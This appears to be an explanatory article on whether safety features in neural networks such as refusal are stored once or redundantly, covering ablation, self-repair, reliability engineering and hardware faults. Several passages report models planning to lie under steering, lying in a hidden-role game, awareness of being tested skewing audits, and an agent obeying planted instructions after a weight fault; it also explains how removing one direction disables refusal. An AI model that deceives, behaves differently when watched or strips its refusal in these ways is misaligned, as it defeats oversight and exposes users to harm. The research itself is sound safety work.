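# Single-sourced versus redundantly encoded safety features in neural networks

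## What it means to store a safety feature once or many times

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the network does its task well. In ordinary training, nobody decides which weights store a given piece of learning. It may be stored in one part that researchers can identify, or in several overlapping parts, in which case losing any one of them changes little.

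A safety feature is anything a network represents or computes that affects whether its behaviour is safe, such as recognition that a request is harmful, a tendency to refuse, knowledge of how to make a weapon, or a habit of lying. Researchers want to read these features, protect some of them and delete others. How well they can do so depends on how many places in the network store each feature.

Suppose a team finds twelve features in a model that are associated with lying, suppresses all twelve, and sees the model answer honestly in every test. The model could still have a thirteenth that none of the tests activated.

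Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from their employer, Anthropic. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity by adding together a few patterns from a long list. Each pattern is a candidate feature. Their longest list had about 34 million patterns, of which about 12 million were in use. These included features for secrecy, treacherous turns and the development of biological weapons. Some affected behaviour. When the team forced the secrecy feature to five times its normal maximum, the model planned, in a scratchpad for its reasoning, to lie to the user. But the list was incomplete. Claude could name every London borough, but the search found features for only about 60% of them. The team thought the full set was quite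 likely orders of magnitude larger than what they had found, and did not know how they would recognise a full set if they had one.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested suppression directly, using a party game in which a player with a hidden role does best by lying about it. All 38 language models they tested lied at least once. In Llama 3.3 70B, they then turned down more than 100 features whose labels mentioned deception. None of their attempts stopped the lying, although the same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas. Redundant storage would explain this, but so would inaccurate labels. An automatic process had written the labels, and in a parallel check with features from Google's Gemma models, most of the "deception" features stayed inactive during the lies. The work is preliminary and cannot separate the two explanations.

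Developers already rely on interventions of this kind. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes trials in which testers inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), reports that a review of internal readouts from the later Claude Mythos 5.2 tied awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. If a model holds that awareness in several places and testers inhibit only some of them, they may wrongly think they are seeing how the model behaves when it is unaware of being tested.

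### The parts of a network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers that contain attention heads and neurons. One complete run from input to output is called a forward pass.

An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For example, a head may fetch information for the word "it" from the noun that "it" refers to, a sentence or two earlier. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel.

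A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and outputs one number, its activation, which is high for some inputs and near zero for others. In a transformer, neurons are grouped into blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each layer has one block, which processes each position in the text separately. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) attributes most feature extraction from text to these blocks.

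Heads and neurons mostly communicate through a shared channel, the residual stream. This is a running list of numbers for each token, which every layer reads and adds its output to. Gaperon, an ordinary model, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token (*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, 2026). Because layers only add, an early contribution stays in the stream until a later layer adds its opposite. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares the stream to an addressable memory.

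A direction is a fixed pattern across those 4,096 numbers. Multiplying the pattern with the stream entry by entry and adding up the products measures how strongly the pattern is present. If the direction stands for harm, a high total means the network has detected something harmful. Many neurons in many layers can write to the same direction, and because they share one stream, researchers can follow a direction from one layer through the others, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) points out.

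The hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions has a good deal of support. Templeton and colleagues adopt it together with the superposition hypothesis that a network fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. If so, erasing one direction also slightly disturbs its neighbours.

Researchers read a concept from a network's activations with a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. A good score shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, because probing detects only correlations.

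Researchers test whether a network uses a part by ablating it, which means switching it off during a forward pass or overwriting its output with a neutral value, and seeing what changes. A "unit" is whichever kind of part the experimenter chooses to ablate or count, such as a neuron, head, layer or direction. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) ablates units at several levels of granularity. A large effect shows that the unit mattered, but a small effect is harder to interpret because the network may not have been using the unit or a backup may have compensated for its loss.

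Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or removing one, as in the secrecy experiment on Claude. It leaves the weights unchanged, so its effect ends when the intervention ends. Unlearning aims for a more lasting effect by changing the trained model itself so that it no longer shows some knowledge or ability, though the model may still contain the knowledge.

### Safeguards and hazards

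Some safety features are safeguards, which developers want to keep working. Refusal of harmful requests is the standard example. Others are hazards, such as weapons knowledge or a habit of cheating on tasks, which developers may want to detect, suppress or delete.

The case for storing a safeguard more than once comes from ordinary engineering. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) note that traditional security systems are often fail-closed, meaning they are designed to deny access when part of the system fails. They describe refusal in current language models as fail-open, because a partial failure leads the model to comply, and they propose running refusal through several independent pathways. *NeuronGuard* (2026) has a similar aim at the level of neurons, and uses training to spread refusal beyond the few neurons it first depends on.

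The preference tends to reverse for a hazard. A developer who wants to delete a model's knowledge of nerve agents would prefer it to be stored in one place, because they could miss any extra copies.

The division between safeguards and hazards is not clean, because the same representation may serve both. A model that cannot tell a nerve agent from a pesticide will also be worse at refusing requests for the nerve agent. Templeton and colleagues make a related point about lying when they distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying. Deleting every feature that responds to deception might remove a model's ability to notice when a user is trying to deceive it. Copies that make a feature harder to delete also need not make it harder to detect, since a probe needs only one place where the signal is strong. Whether a developer wants a feature stored once or many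 times therefore depends on what they plan to do with it, as well as on the feature itself.

### One source or several

A safety feature is single-sourced when every use of it depends on one identified part of the network. It is redundantly encoded when several parts store it and it still works after some of them are lost. A feature that appears in many places may or may not be redundantly encoded, since several different arrangements look alike until someone disables parts of the network and checks whether the feature still works.

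The simplest form of redundancy is exact duplication, in which two neurons have the same inputs and the same effect. Duplicated genes are a close parallel. Knocking out one of a pair often has little effect, while knocking out a gene with no duplicate has a large effect.

Perhaps more often, different parts do the same job in different ways. Suppose one attention head responds to the names of dangerous chemicals and another responds to a stated wish to hurt someone. Most harmful requests activate both, so removing either head would have little effect on how the model handles them. But a request that names the chemical without stating a motive activates only the first. Biologists call this arrangement degeneracy and distinguish it from plain duplication, because the parts are interchangeable only under some conditions. An ablation test using mostly requests that activate both heads would overestimate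 the model's redundancy.

A single representation with many readers differs from redundant encoding. *Talking Heads* found that language models write certain features into small subspaces of the residual stream, from which later layers read them. A probe might then find the same signal at twenty successive layers, which could look like twenty copies. If one early component wrote the signal and the later layers only passed it along, removing that component would remove the signal from all twenty.

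*fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways a feature can span several layers: it can emerge in stages, persist in the residual stream, or come from several MLP blocks working in parallel. Only parallel construction has much chance of providing redundancy. A feature that emerges in stages may even be more fragile than one that a single layer computes, because every stage has to work.

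A model can have many features related to a safety behavior without storing that behavior many times. The forum post *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* examined a model that researchers had trained to deceive, and found 43 features whose activity differed reliably between answers that hid something and answers that admitted it. Some of these features may help produce the deception, some may result from it, and some may track phrasing common to evasive answers. A comparison with the base model suggested that several reflected existing language patterns that the deception training had amplified. Earlier work had also found several refusal features in chat models, but the extra features did not work as backups in the four models that Coalson and Hong tested. Losing one direction was enough to very sharply raise the harmful-compliance rate (the share of harmful test requests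 that a model answers).

### How the count depends on the unit

Even with a clear definition, the number of copies depends on what one counts. Take two neurons that respond to harmful requests, and let each write half of a harm signal to the same direction in the residual stream. Call the direction *r* and give it length 1. On a harmful request each neuron adds 0.5*r*, and a later layer that measures the stream *h* along *r* finds

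*h · r* = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

Switching off one neuron lowers the measurement to 0.5. Replacing *h* with *h* − (*h · r*)*r* instead removes the direction, by subtracting the part of the stream that lies along *r*. This lowers the measurement to 0, even though both neurons are still firing. The feature is therefore stored twice if we count neurons, but only once if we count directions.

The counts in the table are for a later layer that adds up all of its input along the directions in use. Wiring the same signal differently gives different counts.

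| Arrangement | Signal left after losing one neuron | Signal left after losing one direction | Copies by neuron | Copies by direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurons write to one direction | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Two neurons write to a direction each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| One neuron writes to two directions | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Copies can also be counted by layer. If both neurons are in layer 10, ablating that layer removes the whole signal, so the layer count is one. If one of them is in layer 11 instead, the count is two.

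Calling the two neurons "copies" also assumes that half the signal is enough to trigger refusal. If the model refuses whenever the measurement exceeds 0.4, it still refuses after losing either neuron. If the threshold is 0.6, losing either neuron stops refusal, so neither is a spare. The neurons are the same in both cases, and only the part of the model that reads them has changed.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which two features are present across five successive layers, and the network combines them into a third feature that is present in the last three. Analyzing each layer separately would find 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, while an ideal analysis across layers would find three. The paper analyzes layers together with a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but reads and reconstructs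 the activations of several layers at once. On a real model with 18 layers, the crosscoder gave a much less repetitive description than 18 separate autoencoders did, so a good part of what looks like duplication between layers is one feature persisting across them.

Lindsey and colleagues found that most features drift even as they persist, pointing in noticeably different directions at different layers. Someone who counts two patterns as one feature only when they share a direction will therefore get a higher total than someone who counts them as one whenever they respond to the same inputs.

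The measuring tools also introduce discrepancies. A single San Francisco feature in Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary became two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest, although Claude had not changed. Demou and colleagues found a different problem in standard crosscoders, which they trained on eight layers. Judged by the size of its weights, a typical feature drew almost evenly on more than seven layers, but when they blanked out the layers one at a time, it depended on about two.

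A claim that a safeguard or hazard is redundant needs to specify what counts as a copy and how its loss is tested. Even then, many questions remain open, including what extra copies protect against, when a single event disables all of them, how much of a behaviour a network recovers after losing a part, and whether ordinary chat models encode refusal in one direction or several. Developers would like to know whether training can spread a safeguard widely, confine a hazard to a part they can remove, or fix a concept to a direction chosen in advance. They also need to know why deleted knowledge often comes back and which arrangement makes a feature easier to monitor and steer.

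## What extra copies protect against, and when they fail together

Extra copies protect a feature well against faults that affect one copy at a time, but poorly against faults that affect all of them at once. Reliability engineers have formulas for both cases.

If a feature has *k* copies that each fail with probability *p*, and the failures are independent (losing one copy doesn't change the chance of losing another), then all the copies fail together with probability *p*ᵏ. For example, three copies that each fail one time in ten all fail together one time in a thousand (0.1³ = 0.001).

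That figure holds only if one surviving copy is enough. If a safeguard needs at least two of its three copies, it fails whenever two or more are lost, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. This is lower than the 0.1 for a single copy, but 28 times higher than 0.001.

Von Neumann (1956) gave the classic treatment in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He considered circuits in which every logic gate has some chance of giving the wrong output. He carried each signal on a bundle of lines instead of one, and added restoring stages that pulled a mostly correct bundle back towards agreement. Leverentz and Thomas (2018) explain in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* that, with enough redundancy, the chance of error can fall towards zero. The restoring stages are essential because, as Gács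 (1986) stresses, information stored during a computation decays unless something maintains it. Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings, because acceptable reliability required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is one event that disables several copies. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, split its cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which is whatever the copies share that exposes them all to the root cause. If two pressure sensors share one pipe connection and solids plug it, the blockage is the root cause and the connection is the coupling factor. In a neural network, the coupling factor could be a shared layer, a shared direction or shared training data.

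The most widely used model is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It assumes that a fraction β of each copy's failures come from common causes, and that every common cause disables all the copies. The probability of losing everything is then approximately

((1 − β)*p*)ᵏ + β*p*.

If a fifth of failures are common-cause, three copies that each fail with probability 0.1 all fail together with probability 0.08³ + 0.02 ≈ 0.0205. This is about twenty times the 0.001 expected if the copies failed independently.

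| Copies | All fail, β = 0 | All fail, β = 0.01 | All fail, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.0205 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0010 | 0.0200 |

The term β*p* does not depend on *k*, so adding copies cannot bring the risk below it. In the last column, going from three copies to five barely lowers the risk, and reducing what the copies share would lower it far more.

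For industrial equipment, the safety standard IEC 61508 provides a checklist of 37 questions that gives a β between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the device. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the checklist's scores seem arbitrary. Engineers have much less basis for estimating β for features in a neural network, and the 0.2 used here is only an illustration.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) apply the same reasoning to whole safety techniques. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that all ten fail is 10⁻¹⁰ if their failures are independent, but 0.1 if they always fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven failure modes and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failure modes.

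Extra copies make a hazardous feature harder to delete, because a developer has to find every one. If a search has an independent 90% chance of finding each of five copies, it will miss at least one about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). To have a 95% chance of finding all five, it would need about a 99% chance of finding each.

Correlation helps the developer here, because if the five copies are so similar that a search finds either all of them or none, the chance of finding them all returns to 90%.

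### Copies that different people made

N-version programming is meant to make the copies independent by having different people produce them. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs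 failed at once.

The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact arithmetic but gives wrong results when a computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so attending the same university cannot explain them.

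Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them. A rerun with AI coding agents has since given a similar result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested 48 programs that agents had written from the same specification. They counted 429 joint failures, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed.

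*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much correlated failures reduce the benefit of redundancy. Across 224 programming problems and twelve models, voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the gain they would have achieved if they had failed independently, and the share fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model.

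The parts of a single neural network are even less separate, because they learn together from the same data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) similarly argues that if one AI model writes, defends and tests software, its tests are likely to miss the flaws it introduced.

Copies can also fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two harm detectors never fail on half of all requests, and each independently fails 20% of the time on the other half. Each fails on 10% of requests overall, so if their failures were independent across all requests, both would fail on 0.1² = 1%. They actually both fail on 0.5 × 0.2² = 2%. Three such detectors would all fail on 0.4% of requests, four times the 0.1% expected under independence.

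Testing can reveal a strong correlation between failures but has trouble ruling out a weak one. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption that failures are independent at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need. Three thousand tests without a joint failure show only that the joint failure rate is below about one in a thousand, at 95% confidence.

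### Different parts for the same job

Engineers can make copies less likely to fail together by keeping them apart and by making them different. Degeneracy, in which structurally different parts do the same job, provides the second kind of protection. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* compares a boat with twin engines, which is redundant in the ordinary sense, to one with sails and oars, which is degenerate. Bad fuel can stop both engines, but the oars still work when there is no wind for the sails.

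Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman defined the distinction mathematically in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* (1999). They measured how much information the parts of simulated neural systems carried about an output, separately and together. Their measure of redundancy adds up the information in the individual parts and subtracts the information in the whole. Three units that carry the same bit have a redundancy of 3 − 1 = 2 bits, while three units that each carry a different bit have a redundancy of 3 − 3 = 0. Degeneracy was low in both kinds of system, and high when many different parts could affect the output in a similar way and also independently.

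*Networked buffering* notes that a drawback of degeneracy is that it protects some requests better than others. If two parts fail independently, each with probability *p*, the chance that both fail on a request either could handle is *p*². On a request that only one of them can handle, the chance of failure is *p*.

### Random faults and chosen ones

Theory on trained networks shows how much depends on which parts fail. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, asked how many neurons a network can lose, without further training, before its output becomes unacceptable. Take a network with one layer of neurons, each of which outputs a number between 0 and 1. Let ε′ be the network's largest error when intact, ε the largest error its users will accept, and *w* the largest weight that connects a neuron to the output. The network can lose any *N* neurons as long as

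*N* ≤ (ε − ε′) / *w*.

Losing one neuron shifts the output by at most *w*, the largest weight, and ε − ε′ is the room for error. If the intact network is accurate to within 0.02, its users accept an error of up to 0.10, and the largest weight is 0.01, the network can lose any eight neurons. If even one neuron has a weight of 0.05, the guarantee covers the loss of only one neuron.

The formula assumes the worst case, in which an adversary removes the neurons with the largest weights and picks an input on which they all fire near their maximum. Losing neurons at random usually does much less damage. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) derives a separate bound for when a small random fraction of neurons crash, in networks where neighbouring neurons behave alike. Neither bound directly gives a number for today's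 language models, whose neurons generally have no fixed maximum output.

A larger network does not automatically have more protection. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015) reviews older and partly contradictory experiments. Tai found that a Hopfield network, an early model of associative memory, could tolerate losses of up to 40%. Carter and Segee found that pruning multilayer networks did not significantly reduce their fault tolerance, which suggests that the spare neurons had contributed little to it.

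When damage is deliberate, the copies can't be assumed to fail independently, because whoever causes the damage can target what they share. In the earlier example, two neurons write to one direction. If random faults independently disable each neuron with probability 0.1, both fail with probability 0.01. But someone who removes the direction erases both contributions every time, without needing to know which neurons write to it. The feature's β therefore depends on the threat as well as on the network.

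The same applies to a developer who deliberately removes a hazard. They measure what drives the unwanted behaviour and tend to find whatever the copies have in common, so copies that don't share it are the most likely to remain.

### What dropout does and does not guarantee

Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, so that the network learns not to depend on any particular one. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui mention it as a way to prepare a network for failures in use. Dropout is normally off when the finished model runs, so all units are active.

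Dropout encourages a network to perform well on average when units are removed at random, as they were in training. It does not guarantee that the network survives the loss of every set of units of a given size. If dropout switches off each neuron with probability 0.1, the chance that it switches off ten particular neurons together is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Training therefore almost never prepares the network to lose those ten neurons, but someone who has identified them could switch them all off deliberately.

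Dropout also does little to protect a shared direction. Suppose a thousand neurons each write a thousandth of a harm signal to the same direction. Switching off a random tenth of them leaves about 90% of the signal, so the network still works well, but removing the direction removes the whole signal. Dropout can thus increase the number of copies counted by neuron while the number counted by direction stays at one.

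Ordinary dropout trains the network for average performance across all its training data, and harmful requests may be a tiny part of that data. Masking neurons during refusal training applies the same idea specifically to refusal.

### Hardware faults in language models

Hardware faults cause untargeted damage to models. A cosmic ray or a worn chip can flip a bit in one of the numbers a model uses, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected single bit flips into three language models on 13 tasks. Average accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points. Errors in the early and middle layers mostly faded as later layers processed them, while errors in the last three or four layers did more harm because little computation remained to correct them.

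The position of the flipped bit mattered even more. In one test on the Phi model, flipping the most significant exponent bit of a number cut accuracy to about 63%, while flips at every other position left it above 80%. That bit controls the scale of the number, so flipping it can make a small value enormous. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui proved that no network can tolerate even one faulty neuron if it can send an arbitrarily large value, so spare copies help little when a faulty part's output can overwhelm theirs.

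In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) tested safety-related behaviour directly. They flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight and then ran the model as an agent, for a total of 6,814 runs, including fault-free ones for comparison. On a test of whether agents obey malicious instructions planted in the material they read, the average barely changed. For Qwen3.6-27B, the rate was 32.7% without faults and 32.5% with them.

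At least one fault was much more harmful than the average. The team took a fault that had caused a security failure and reran the whole test with that fault in place. The model obeyed planted instructions 43% of the time, up from 31%, while its success at ordinary tasks went from 56% to 58%. In the part of the test set in Slack, a workplace messaging app, it obeyed planted instructions 92% of the time, up from 57%. A check of ordinary performance would have missed the damage. The team picked this fault because it did harm, so the result is weak evidence of how common such faults are, but it shows that one damaged weight can weaken a safeguard without making the model less useful.

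Hardware faults during training can reach every copy of a feature, because each training step can change weights throughout the model. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on machines known to give wrong results without warning. Most of the models fine-tuned on faulty machines performed about as well as the one trained on a healthy machine, but on some machines the training error spiked, and in some cases this corrupted the weights completely. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) proposes recomputing the latest training step when an update looks suspicious. In tests on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, this effectively limited the damage. The method discards the bad update before the model builds on it, so it doesn't require any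 copy of the feature to have survived.

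## Self-repair when part of a network is removed

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three of its 144 attention heads, all in the later layers, are mainly responsible for copying the right name to the output. The model still picks "Mary" when those three heads are removed.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) measured the damage with the answer margin, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The margin averaged 2.57 in the intact model, and ablating the three heads lowered it by only 0.28. These scores are logits, the numbers a model converts into probabilities, and a margin of *d* makes the right name *e*ᵈ times as likely as the wrong one. The odds on "Mary" were therefore about 13 to 1 before the ablation and about 10 to 1 after it.

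When the three main heads were removed, eight other heads compensated, and their direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the main heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times the total damage of ablating them separately. If the heads had contributed independently, the ratio would have been about 1.

Self-repair is the partial recovery of a behaviour within the same forward pass after an ablation. It happens without any change to the weights, unlike relearning, in which further training restores removed knowledge. Models can also recover from misspelled or missing words in their input, which *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) treats as related to self-repair but distinct from it.

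Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) discovered the backup heads while checking their results for *Interpretability in the Wild*. They had traced the name task backwards from the output and found heads that detect the repeated name, heads that turn attention away from it, and "name movers" that copy the remaining name. To check that they had missed no name movers, they ablated all the ones they knew, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. The margin fell by only 5%. They then searched the ablated model for heads that now affected the output, and labelled the eight strongest as backups.

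Four of the eight backup heads behaved much like the main heads in the intact model. Of the others, two copied both names equally, one favoured the wrong name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. This is closer to degeneracy than to plain duplication, so the backups may cover for the main heads less well on other kinds of sentence. Wang and colleagues also found two heads that made the right name less likely, which perhaps limits the penalty for confident mistakes. They guessed that dropout during training had produced the backups.

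### The Hydra effect and the search for a mechanism

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed that self-repair can occur in a model trained without dropout. They found it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, and named the effect after the monster of Greek myth that grew new heads to replace lost ones.

The team gave the model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with that layer's output from a different prompt, and compared two measures of its importance. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the answer's score. Its total effect is how much the score changes when later layers can also respond to the ablation. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though it should be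 at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

Later layers compensated in two ways. In the examples the team examined closely, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer after an earlier attention layer was ablated. Some late MLP blocks, which had been lowering the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score.

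Whole layers are large units, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text, in models that included GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

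Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete. The model could compensate almost fully for a head's removal on one token and hardly at all on the next. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism, and identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

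Part of the recovery comes from normalisation. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. An ablation tends to make the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and whatever remains in the stream counts for more. Let *S* be the divisor in the intact model, *S*′ the divisor after the ablation, *L* the correct token's original score, and Δ*D* the change in the head's direct effect. If no later head or neuron reacts, the score changes by

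(*S*/*S*′ − 1)*L* + (*S*/*S*′)Δ*D*.

Suppose the score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the 0.5 lost. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

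The other mechanism is called anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score, and a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can account for much of this self-repair. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final layer, made up for a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. But the neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt. For a head in the smaller Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

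It is still unclear why training produces self-repair, since a finished model doesn't normally lose heads or layers. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would favor networks that can work without them. Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that the residual stream holds a draft answer and each layer corrects its remaining errors. If an early head fails to copy the name, a later head can then do it. They report as supporting evidence that the backup heads also copy names on ordinary text, where the main heads are intact. They also mention, as evidence against it, that some basic heads, such as those that track the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

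### The counterweight account

Anti-erasure doesn't require a backup component, because the neuron that seems to help was already active and has only stopped opposing the head. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this kind of constant opposition explains self-repair in general. In this account, most apparent backups are counterweights, which respond to the main signal at a fixed rate whether or not the network is damaged. Removing the signal therefore removes the response.

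The researchers tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged whether simple statements were true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the margin between the right verdict and the wrong one.

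An ordinary ablation compares a network with and without the core. Two readings cannot distinguish a unit that switches on when the core fails from one that responds in proportion to the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal by degrees, along what they call a dose axis. If a core neuron has activation *a* on one statement and *a*′ on its partner, the midpoint is *m* = (*a* + *a*′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = *a*′ − *a*. At dose λ, they set the neuron to

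*a*(λ) = *m* − (λ/2)Δ.

Suppose the neuron has activation 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Then *m* = 4, Δ = −4 and *a*(λ) = 4 + 2λ. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at 6, its value on the true statement. A dose of 0 sets it to 4, which favours neither verdict. A dose of −1 sets it to 2, its value on the false statement.

Switching the neuron off sets it to 0, which is a dose of −2. This removes the signal for "true" and gives the model a signal for "false" twice as strong as the one the false statement produces. Replacing the activation with an average, or with a value from another prompt, also applies a dose, which varies between prompts. This could account for some of the noise in earlier measurements of self-repair.

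At each dose, the team measured what every later unit contributed to the right verdict. They replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, in the same altered model, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. The contribution *E* is positive if the unit supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. Between doses of −1 and 1, it roughly followed a straight line:

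*E*(λ) = own + γλ.

The constant "own" is the unit's contribution when the core favours neither verdict, and γ is how strongly the unit is coupled to the core. γ is negative for counterweights and positive for relays, which pass on the core's signal. The table applies the law to two neurons in the Mistral model, using the study's fitted values of "own" and γ for true and false statements together.

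| Neuron | Own | γ | *E* at λ = 1 (intact) | *E* at λ = 0 (signal removed) | *E* at λ = −1 (signal reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 31, no. 8773 | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.791 | −0.393 | 0.005 |
| Layer 24, no. 4907 | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.188 |

Removing the core's signal raises the layer 31 neuron's contribution by 0.398, but the neuron still pushes against the correct verdict, only less strongly than before. A researcher who looked only at the increase might mistake the neuron for a backup.

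The layer 24 neuron also counts as a counterweight because its γ is negative. But it behaves like a backup, contributing almost nothing in the intact model and supporting the right verdict once the signal is gone. A unit with a straight-line response can therefore still be a backup. It needs no switch to detect the failure because it already responds to the core in the intact model.

Of the 81 units that could receive the core's signal, 68 had a coupling reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, but the ratio may differ elsewhere because the team chose units whose output promotes or suppresses words such as "true" and "lie". Of the other 13 units, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the significance threshold.

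The team fitted each line to three doses (1, 0 and −1) and then tested it at two doses in between, 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the response is smooth and nearly straight, but not that it is exactly straight. Joining the measured points on either side predicted the responses at the new doses better than the fitted line did, and so did a slightly curved line. Beyond −1 the responses generally levelled off, so the law doesn't extend to strong interventions, including some ordinary ablations.

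Ahmad and colleagues then returned to the name task in GPT-2 small, with two of the main heads as the core. Ten heads in the published circuit are in later layers, where the intervention can affect them. Seven of these followed the law, all as counterweights, including five that Wang and colleagues had labelled as backups. The strongest was one of the two heads that lower the right name's score, with a γ of −0.886, seven times the size of the next. Of the remaining three heads, two showed no clear response and one had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the team controlled the strongest counterweight along with the core.

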